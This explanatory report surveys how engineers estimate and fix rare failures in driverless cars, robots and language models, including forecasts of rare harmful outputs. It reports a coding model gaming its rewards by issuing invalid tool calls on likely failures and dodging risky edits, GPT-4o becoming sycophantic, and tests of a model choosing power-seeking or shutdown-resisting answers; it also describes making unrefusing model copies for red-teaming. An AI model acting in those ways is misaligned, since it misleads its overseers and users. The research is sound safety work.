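Engineers can measure how similar events are instead of sorting them into kinds, though they still have to decide what counts as similar. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good-Turing to the chance that the next event will be farther than a chosen distance from everything seen so far. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the chance that the next event will closely resemble a kind seen exactly once, or any other chosen number of times. Yi proves that allowing for overlapping resemblances increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

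The missing mass also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen events are. The 1.5% could consist of odd-looking trailers that cause a moment's hesitation, or it could include a car coming the wrong way. Koopman compares the problem to a lottery, where the results of a million tickets would probably not include the grand prize, the outcome people care about most. ISO 21448 requires the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be small, though *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no number. The missing mass can provide only an upper limit on that chance.

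Engineers can narrow the limit by counting serious exceptions separately. If 12 of the 150 kinds seen once were serious, the chance that the next exception is both new and serious would be about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This estimate would be rough because it is based on only 12 kinds, and its standard error would be at least 0.03 percentage points. If none of the kinds seen once were serious, the estimate would be zero, even though the first serious one might not have happened yet.

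## Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A failure can be too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand prompts, or even in a large replay of real conversations, and still happen often among the billions of prompts that users send each day. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers either extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test or sample prompts and answers in a way that makes failures common enough to count.

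### Elicitation probability

A language model normally chooses each word at random, using probabilities it calculates as it goes. The same prompt can therefore produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. A test that collects one answer per prompt would almost certainly record this prompt as safe.

Jones and colleagues instead use each prompt's **elicitation probability**, the probability that the model's answer to that prompt shows a particular behaviour. In this example it is 0.01%. These probabilities can provide information about failures even when none occur during testing, just as near misses provide information about crashes.

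For a deployment with *n* prompts, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk. The **worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts. The **behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The **aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of the *n* answers shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

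Aggregate risk can be high even if every prompt looks safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the worst-query risk is also 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extending the line

All three measures depend heavily on the riskiest prompts. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. A deployment of 100,000 prompts should contain about one above *Q*(100,000), so Jones and colleagues use that value as their forecast of the worst-query risk. A test of 1,000 prompts is too small to measure *Q*(100,000) directly.

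They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory predicts that for many distributions the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially once the score is high enough, a pattern called a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

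Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.00001 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 0.001. Between these thresholds, the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 5 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.6.

| Share of prompts above the threshold | Minus the logarithm of the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 5 | 0.001% |
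| 0.1% (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 1.08 | 8.3% |

The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about 8% of the time, although no prompt in the test produced it much more than 0.1% of the time. The same line implies that about one prompt in 32 million would have an elicitation probability above 50%, and that at least one failure in 100,000 answers would be more likely than not.

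Small errors in the measurements can cause large errors in the forecast. If the top 0.1% threshold were 0.03% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1.8%. If it were 0.3%, the forecast would be 23%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

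Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts, then divided these into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

Measuring an elicitation probability by collecting thousands of answers takes a lot of computation. Most of the experiments therefore used a proxy, the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single run. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts in each test, so ordinary prompts as well as risky ones determined the forecast.

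| What they forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

Of the misuse forecasts that used a test of 900 prompts to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that accurate. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 90,000 were wrong by an average factor of 16. If 86% of those were also within a factor of ten, the other 14% were wrong by an average factor of at least about 300.

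Such errors matter less than they seem to, because the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny. If a forecast of one in a trillion is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the risk is still negligible. The average absolute error for worst-query risk was below two percentage points.

The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk, and its overestimates grow as the forecast extends further beyond the test.

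In a smaller experiment more relevant to developers, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk, the highest probability that any one prompt produces such an answer, were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. The riskiest prompts followed a straight line for many topics but not all.

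The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. Anthropic's summary of the work gives an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability of the worst choice, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do in a real task.

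### The assumption of unchanged prompts

The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. The experiments therefore tested the forecasts on rare events but not under distribution shift. In deployment, attackers change their prompts when one approach fails, and people find new uses for a more capable model.

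The test must also be large enough to include the kinds of prompt that produce the highest scores in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that is far more effective than anything in the others. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about five that use the trick, so the forecast could be too low even if the line fit the test scores perfectly.

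The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but nobody can check it without a billion prompts. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can correct the line as data arrive and notice when the prompts change.

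Developers might also be able to make a system's failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a training method that randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment. The agent learns to behave so that the forecast predicts the tail of its risk scores well. The paper applies the method to systems other than language models.

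### Low-probability estimation

The proxy is a weak point in these forecasts because a model can express the same harmful information in many different sentences. Other researchers have tried to estimate small probabilities directly. ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, calls this task **low-probability estimation** and compared several methods for it in a 2024 paper by Wu and Hilton.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often random prompts would lead a model to output one particular token (a word or part of a word). The model always gave its most likely next token, so its output depended only on the prompt. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and plain sampling would usually not find the token in that many runs.

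Importance sampling of the prompts gave the most accurate estimates. The main alternative was to record the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to them and extend it to the values at which the model would produce the target token. This method has an advantage when nobody can find a failing input. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

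ARC hopes to use such estimates on models that behave well in training but badly in use. A tester could choose an input distribution broad enough to give some tiny probability to anything the model might later encounter, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. That would turn a distribution shift into a rare event. Wu and Hilton were far from this goal. Their models had only one to four layers, their prompts were strings of independent random tokens, and a simple filter could block any single token that worried developers.

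Later work has applied the approach to more useful questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling on tasks that models almost always get right, and estimated error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions for the same precision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still studies single tokens, but proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

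In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that outsiders can use because it needs only a model's written answers. They convert random numbers into prompts, keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers and search for more like them, as in the splitting method for simulators. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. These rates apply only to the artificial prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

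### Repeated answers to one prompt

Random sampling can also cause a model to fail, even when the prompt stays the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much checking a single answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they collected one answer made up of the model's most likely tokens, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

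| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes by this judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a safe model. It flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers, but that rate could be higher for models that write differently.

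Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model to avoid collecting 10,000 answers every time. To make the copy less likely to refuse, they took the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and added it to the copy's activity as it wrote. They then blended the copy with the original to keep the two similar and the importance weights stable.

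This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from plain sampling would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for the riskiest rewording it was 0.15%. The lower figure is uncertain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm it and importance sampling can miss whole groups of failures. The higher figures are more reliable, since ordinary sampling on the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at rates consistent with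 the estimates.

They then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This replaced the proxy that Jones and colleagues had used, but it was a much easier forecast because the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test, and random splitting would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Reaching rarer answers

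In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics. They start with a complete answer, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring answers with more of the property they are looking for. Repeating this many times produces extreme answers. The researchers can recover the original probabilities by running the process with several strengths of preference and combining the results.

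Dorman and colleagues tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million answers were enough to study text that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Some of it was extremely repetitive, with one syllable recurring dozens of times, yet the model assigned it a fairly high probability. The researchers expect their estimates for the rarest text to be right only to within an order of magnitude, because doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly 100%.

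The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Reading difficulty provides such a score, but a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a database, does not. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the method on the appearance of a particular token, where a small edit may bring an answer no closer to the target. In that test, which used far fewer than 8 million answers, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

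*Iterative Unalignment* instead retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. The model's probabilities give the exact chance that a given token appears, so the researchers could check their estimates down to one in a billion. After training, 128 answers were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average, for events rarer than one in 10 million. For these events, the method used over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even including training.

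Training takes more computation than it saves when an event is fairly common. For three tokens that appeared in a set order in 0.26% of answers, the method used about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. It saved computation only when such sequences were rarer than a threshold somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model without retraining it or making an unsafe copy. They have it write many answers at once and pause it at intervals to duplicate unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, so the final estimate is correct on average even if they choose poorly which answers to duplicate.

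In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, this method was off by 14% to 26% on three kinds of harmful request, while Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129%. But the comparison is weak evidence about rare failures, because these failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers. At those rates, by the usual formula, plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 7% to 28%. On a rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling.

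The clearer advantage is that developers can reuse the answers if they change their definition of harm. When the researchers widened the definition to cover milder cases, the methods that had concentrated on the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the new method's errors were between 1% and 14%.

In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri returned to extrapolation. They combined a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that no longer refuses requests, in varying proportions. If 10% of answers are harmful when the original has a weight of 0.6, and 1% when it has a weight of 0.7, continuing the trend gives 0.001% for the original alone. They found that the logarithm of the rate fell in roughly a straight line as the original's weight rose, though they have no theory that guarantees it.

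They report needing up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to identify which prompts would produce a harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, among prompts that had produced none in 100. This task differs from estimating the rate, because a method could get every probability wrong by a factor of ten and still sort the prompts correctly. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared it with used the unrefusing model directly, without the blending that Angell and colleagues rely on.

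### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Accuracy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 900 prompts with known elicitation probabilities | 86% within a factor of ten for 90,000 prompts | Test prompts like those in deployment, and a straight tail |
| Angell and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, plus tuning | Similar to 10 to 20 times as many plain answers | Model weights, harmful examples and a judge |
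| Dorman and colleagues | About 8 million answers for one prompt | Roughly the right order of magnitude | A score that changes gradually |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | 38,400 training answers, then 128 per estimate | 95% within a factor of about 15 | Model weights and a training signal related to the event |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,024 to 14,336 answers per prompt | About twice as efficient as plain sampling at one in 80,000 | Access to the model's internal activity |
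| Pernice and Aranguri | Up to 30 times fewer answers | Sorts prompts as well as plain sampling | A less safe version of the model, and a straight trend |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, events and measures of error. The method of Jones and colleagues also forecasts risk across a whole set of prompts, while the other five estimate it for one prompt at a time. Developers could combine the two approaches by using one of the five to estimate the elicitation probability of each test prompt efficiently, then extrapolating to a larger set of prompts as Jones and colleagues do.

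Most of these methods require access that only the developer of a proprietary model has. Dorman and colleagues say that theirs needs only a model's answers, so outside evaluators could use it through an ordinary paid service. They generated about a billion tokens, which would be a substantial cost for an outsider but a trivial one for a large developer. Google's systems would process that many tokens in a few seconds at the volume the company reported in 2025.

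All these experiments are simpler than the work people now give to AI agents. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason before answering, and the longest outputs in *Iterative Unalignment* were 50 tokens. An agent's work involves far more choices, which makes importance weights less stable. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

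## Turning field exceptions into better systems

To fix a failure, developers usually need examples of it, not just an estimate of how often it will happen. For rare failures, the deployed system is often the best source of examples. Many companies therefore save exceptions from the field, use them to change the system, release a new version, and repeat the process when the new version encounters other exceptions.

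### One exception, step by step

Suppose a driverless car approaches a parked car transporter whose loading ramp reaches into the lane. The software mistakes the thin, sloping ramp for road surface and brakes hard at the last moment. Nobody is hurt. The developer might then proceed as follows:

1. A **trigger**, which is a rule for selecting moments of operation to save and examine, detects the hard braking. The car uploads the 20 seconds before it.
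2. One recording is too little to learn from, so engineers search the fleet's logs for similar scenes. They find 400 lowered ramps, most of which caused no trouble.
3. People mark the ramp in each recording, or a model too large and slow to run in the car does it for them.
4. Engineers retrain the software on some of these recordings, or add a rule, such as leaving more room around parked transporters.
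5. They add the remaining ramps to the regression tests, which every new release must pass, and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has got worse.
6. They install the release in a small part of the fleet and extend it gradually.

The last step limits the harm from a bad release but may not reveal it. If 1% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week gets the new software, those cars will cover 40,000 miles in the first week. Even a release with ten times Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes would have less than a one-in-four chance of causing an injury crash over that distance, so engineers have to look for more common signs of trouble, such as hard braking.

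Waymo runs a more automated version of this loop. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model called the Critic searches recorded drives for poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it only after a safety review. In that review, a steering committee and a safety board compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the loop uses reports from riders and local communities, and that software labels the data.

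### Choosing what to save

Tesla's fleet produces 500 years of driving data every day, according to EVBase's report on an October 2025 company talk. Watching it all at normal speed would take about 550,000 people working eight-hour days. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by codecompass00, describes a loop in which small classifiers in each car score what the car encounters. When a score passes a threshold, the car uploads the clip, and people review and label it for the next round of training.

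Different triggers find different failures.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes over | Mistakes that an attentive person notices | Subtle errors, and any error with nobody watching |
| The system calls for remote help | Situations it recognises as difficult | Mistakes it makes confidently |
| A near miss, such as hard braking | Dangers it detects late | Dangers it never detects, if luck prevents a crash |
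| Two models disagree | Cases on which training left the answer open | Errors that both models make |
| Users complain | Behaviour that people notice and dislike | Harm that people overlook or enjoy |
| The input gets a high score for unfamiliarity | Objects and scenes that were rare in training | Bad decisions about familiar things |

Near misses are easy to record because they show up in a car's movements. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence for its supervised driving system, reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with the system on than in manually driven Teslas. But the supervising driver can step in before emergency braking starts, so catching some near misses would require recording driver takeovers too. Recording both kinds of event might still have missed the Waymo car that slowed down and continued into flood water with nobody aboard.

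A trigger can also save the wrong moment. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes how it trains its robots and gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket for the coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier, and a recording that starts at the failed insertion would miss that mistake.

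When an event is very rare, most of what a trigger saves will be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about one flag in a hundred would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms.

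### Detecting unfamiliar input

Detectors of unfamiliar input are meant to find exceptions before anything goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe two broad approaches. One measures how much an input differs from the training data, usually by comparing the network's internal representations, because distances between raw images mean little. The other measures how uncertain the model is about its answer, for example by training several copies and checking whether they agree.

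The simplest measure of uncertainty is the model's own confidence, but it is often high when the model is wrong about unfamiliar input. A typical classifier calculates a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of answer *i* = e^(score *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all answers)

Suppose a classifier has only the classes "road", "car" and "pedestrian", and gives the loading ramp scores of 8, 2 and 1. The formula turns these into a 99.7% probability of "road". The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so they cannot indicate that the object belongs to none of the classes. Training taught the classifier to separate roads from cars and pedestrians, but did not require it to give similar scores to all three classes for a ramp.

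The other methods can miss the same error. If the network represents the ramp much as it represents road, the ramp will lie close to thousands of training examples and look familiar. Several copies trained on the same data may all have learned to treat flat grey surfaces as road, so they will agree. Developers can adjust a model's confidence until it matches the error rate on known data, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the match is hard to maintain once conditions change.

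Unfamiliar input is also often harmless. An oddly shaped cloud and an unmarked cable may be equally new to a delivery drone, but only the cable can bring it down. Sinha and colleagues therefore pose the open research question of whether a monitor could use information from the whole robot to predict that the robot's decisions are about to go wrong.

### Mining driving data for rare objects

Once a trigger has found one exception, engineers need more like it. In a Waymo experiment published in 2022, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of choosing them. They trained a lidar-based detector on a tenth of a public data set, then selected another 1,268 tracks (recordings of one object over time), about 3% of those remaining, for people to label. They tested performance on rare objects using large vehicles, which made up under 4% of the total.

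| How they chose the extra tracks | Share that were large vehicles | Score on large vehicles | Score on regular vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.355 | 0.881 |
| Copies of the detector disagreed | 13.7% | 0.353 | 0.879 |
| Copies disagreed, hard cases removed | 24.6% | 0.478 | 0.893 |
| Rare representation | 30.6% | 0.483 | 0.888 |

Selecting by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as random selection but did not improve the detector. The detector improved once Jiang and colleagues also removed hard cases, such as distant or almost hidden objects. They also used the correct labels to select tracks that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about, but this gave a large-vehicle score of only 0.341. A developer who retrains on every recorded mistake may therefore gain little.

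The best combination used rareness, the filter for hard cases and better automatic labelling of everything else. It produced the 31% gain on large vehicles described earlier, while the score on regular vehicles hardly changed, going from 0.910 before the extra labels to 0.909. This is good evidence that selection matters, but vehicle size is a crude substitute for rarity, and the experiment measured detection in recordings rather than driving. Companies still search their fleet data for rare cases in this way. For example, Motional, a driverless car company, has built a data set of 20,000 clips of rare situations, checked by people and models, to train driving models to reason about them.

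### Retraining without spoiling ordinary cases

Suppose the 400 ramps join a training set of 4 million scenes. Only one scene in 10,000 contains a ramp, and about 90% of training batches of 1,000 scenes contain none. Engineers can compensate by **oversampling**, showing the model each ramp 100 times as often, so that an average batch contains about ten. With **reweighting**, they leave the frequencies alone but count each error on a ramp 100 times. The average effect on training is the same, but it comes from large updates on the few batches that contain a ramp, which can make training less stable.

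Both methods can cause false alarms on ordinary roads. Suppose that among images that could show either a ramp or a harmless shadow, one in 1,000 shows a ramp. A model trained on the natural frequencies should put the chance of a ramp at 0.1%. Making ramps 100 times as common in training multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the estimate to about 9%. If the car brakes whenever the chance of an obstacle exceeds 5%, it will brake for shadows, and the driver behind may hit it. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the model's odds by 100 after training. Even after this correction, the model may recognise clear cases better, because it has learned more about what ramps look like.

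Oversampling also makes it easier for a model to memorise the 400 recordings. Engineers can add variety with synthetic variants of a real case, for example by using the Waymo World Model to change the weather, the time of day or the other road users. But 50 variants of one scene all contain the same ramp, so they may teach the model to recognise that ramp in any weather without helping it recognise a ramp of another shape.

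A model trained on variants can also learn the simulator's mistakes. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the driverless vehicle company Waabi, argues in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism. Waabi gives its own simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. The score is a useful check for common manoeuvres, but a high average could hide large errors in the rare scenes engineers most want to simulate.

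A rule requires no retraining and can take effect quickly, but it also makes the system perform worse in some ordinary cases. For example, a car that leaves more room around every parked transporter will sometimes block traffic when the ramp is up.

### Robots that learn from corrections and practice

Some of the clearest measurements of this kind of loop come from robotics, because researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times before and after retraining. A robot that learns only by imitating people makes small mistakes that put it in positions its training data did not cover, and there it makes larger ones. One remedy is for a person to take control when this happens and show the robot how to recover.

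Physical Intelligence combined such corrections with practice, in which the robot tries the task by itself and people record whether it succeeded. *π∗0.6*, the company's technical paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), describes training a second model to predict how much time the robot still needs to finish. Actions that shorten the predicted time by enough are labeled good and other actions bad, except that human corrections are always labeled good. The robot's model trains on all the actions with these labels, and in use the software prompts it for good actions.

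This roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one failure, in which the earlier model folded T-shirts with the collar in the wrong place. They laid the shirts out in a way that often caused this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

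Corrections have limits as training data. Physical Intelligence notes that their quality depends on a person recognising when to step in and then doing the task well, which works better for glaring mistakes than for slow or clumsy movements. The company's later work, *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), uses trial and error to learn delicate steps such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

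In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model for eight tasks on 16 robots, including restocking shelves and making tea. Its average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a model that only imitated people. Most of the gain came from retraining on recordings the team already had, including failures, which raised the score to 0.88. About 60 robot-hours of further practice during deployment added the last 0.07. When they trained the model on human corrections instead, the average reached 0.85, but the score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

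*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger system with up to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar passages. It then oversamples those passages, so the model trains more on what other robots did in similar positions. People label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment, but they give no further demonstrations.

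Before this stage, a model trained on demonstrations and corrections packed phones successfully 79.2% of the time. With data from 96 robots, the rate rose to 98.3%. In an experiment with 16 robots, the model reached 86.7% with selection but only 64.2% when it trained on all successes equally, worse than before the retraining. Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement extended beyond the robots that produced the data. The 98.3% result includes two failures in 120 trials, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

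### Chat and coding models

OpenAI followed a similar process when it retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on AI. The company defined good and bad answers in written guidelines and consulted more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers. OpenAI estimated that after the October 2025 update, answers in real use broke these guidelines 65% to 80% less often.

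On a deliberately hard test about severe mental health symptoms, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. But the same guidelines shaped both the training and the automated grading, so a gap in the guidelines could go unnoticed in both. Clinicians provided a partly separate check. They found 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than with GPT-4o, an older model, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

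OpenAI also extended its regression tests by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI later gave models summaries of earlier safety-relevant context and, on GPT-5.5 Instant, measured improvements of 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of self-harm. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred.

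The coding tool Cursor has a much faster feedback loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into training rewards for its Composer model. Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest and mostly concern everyday use rather than rare failures.

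*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows 15 versions of a conversational model from January 2024 to April 2025, eight of them after launch. The model's developers tracked failures and unnecessary refusals as well as usage. Without such checks, a loop that rewards engagement could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, when user approval helped make the model sycophantic.

### How the loop fails

Errors that set off no trigger never enter the loop, and training can make them more common. Cursor's Composer model sometimes produced invalid commands when it tried to use a tool such as a file reader. Cursor originally discarded those examples, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to produce invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it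 did not write. The engineers had to notice both problems before they could fix them by changing the rewards.

Waymo's loop could have a related weakness because the company derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from one underlying model. Waymo says that the driving software risks "grading its own homework" without a discerning Critic, but the Critic could share the software's errors. If the model represents a loading ramp as road, the software may drive at it, the simulator may render it inaccurately and the Critic may not flag a problem. Reports from riders and the public are valuable because they don't depend on the model.

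Developers can estimate how many exceptions go undetected by comparing two triggers. Suppose that in one month, a test fleet records 80 exceptions through human takeovers and 50 through passenger complaints, with 20 appearing in both lists. Complaints then caught a quarter of the exceptions known from takeovers. If the triggers are independent, complaints probably caught about a quarter of all exceptions, so the total is about 200. The two lists contain 110 different exceptions, so about 90 went undetected. The true number is probably higher, because obvious errors tend to set off both triggers and some errors can set off neither.

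Retraining can also fix the recorded failure without fixing others of the same kind. If the 400 ramps belong to only 12 transporters, a random split will put the same vehicles in the training data and the regression tests, and the model can pass by remembering them. Keeping three of the transporters out of training would better test whether the model can handle unfamiliar ones. Amin and colleagues evaluated their robots in the same settings where they had collected the new data, so their results provide little evidence about other kitchens or factories. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that on three of its harder tasks, corrections from a single robot could make the model perform worse on other robots than it had before, possibly because it had adapted to one workplace and one operator.

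Some failures are hard to turn into tests. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay on robotics, gives the example of a shipment of cardboard sheets that stick together. Engineers can reproduce the sheets' shape to the millimetre in a simulator and still not know whether the simulated sheets will stick together as the real ones do.

New training can damage old abilities, as it did for Wang and colleagues' tea-making robots. To reduce this risk, Amin and colleagues start each round from the original model and retrain it on all the data collected for the task, because repeatedly modifying the latest version can cause it to drift. Wang and colleagues mix old recordings with new ones and keep part of the network fixed during practice. Both precautions preserve only the abilities that the old data cover. Similarly, regression tests can detect damage only to abilities that someone has thought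 to test.

Returns also tend to fall as the common exceptions run out. When Jiang and colleagues labelled the rarest 3% of tracks, the large-vehicle score rose from 0.419 to 0.571. Labelling another 3% raised it to 0.612, and after a third 3% it was 0.606. By then the detector had matched one trained on labels for the whole data set, so labelling more of it could add little. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human corrections also stopped helping on two tasks as the fleet grew, and began to make the results worse on a third.

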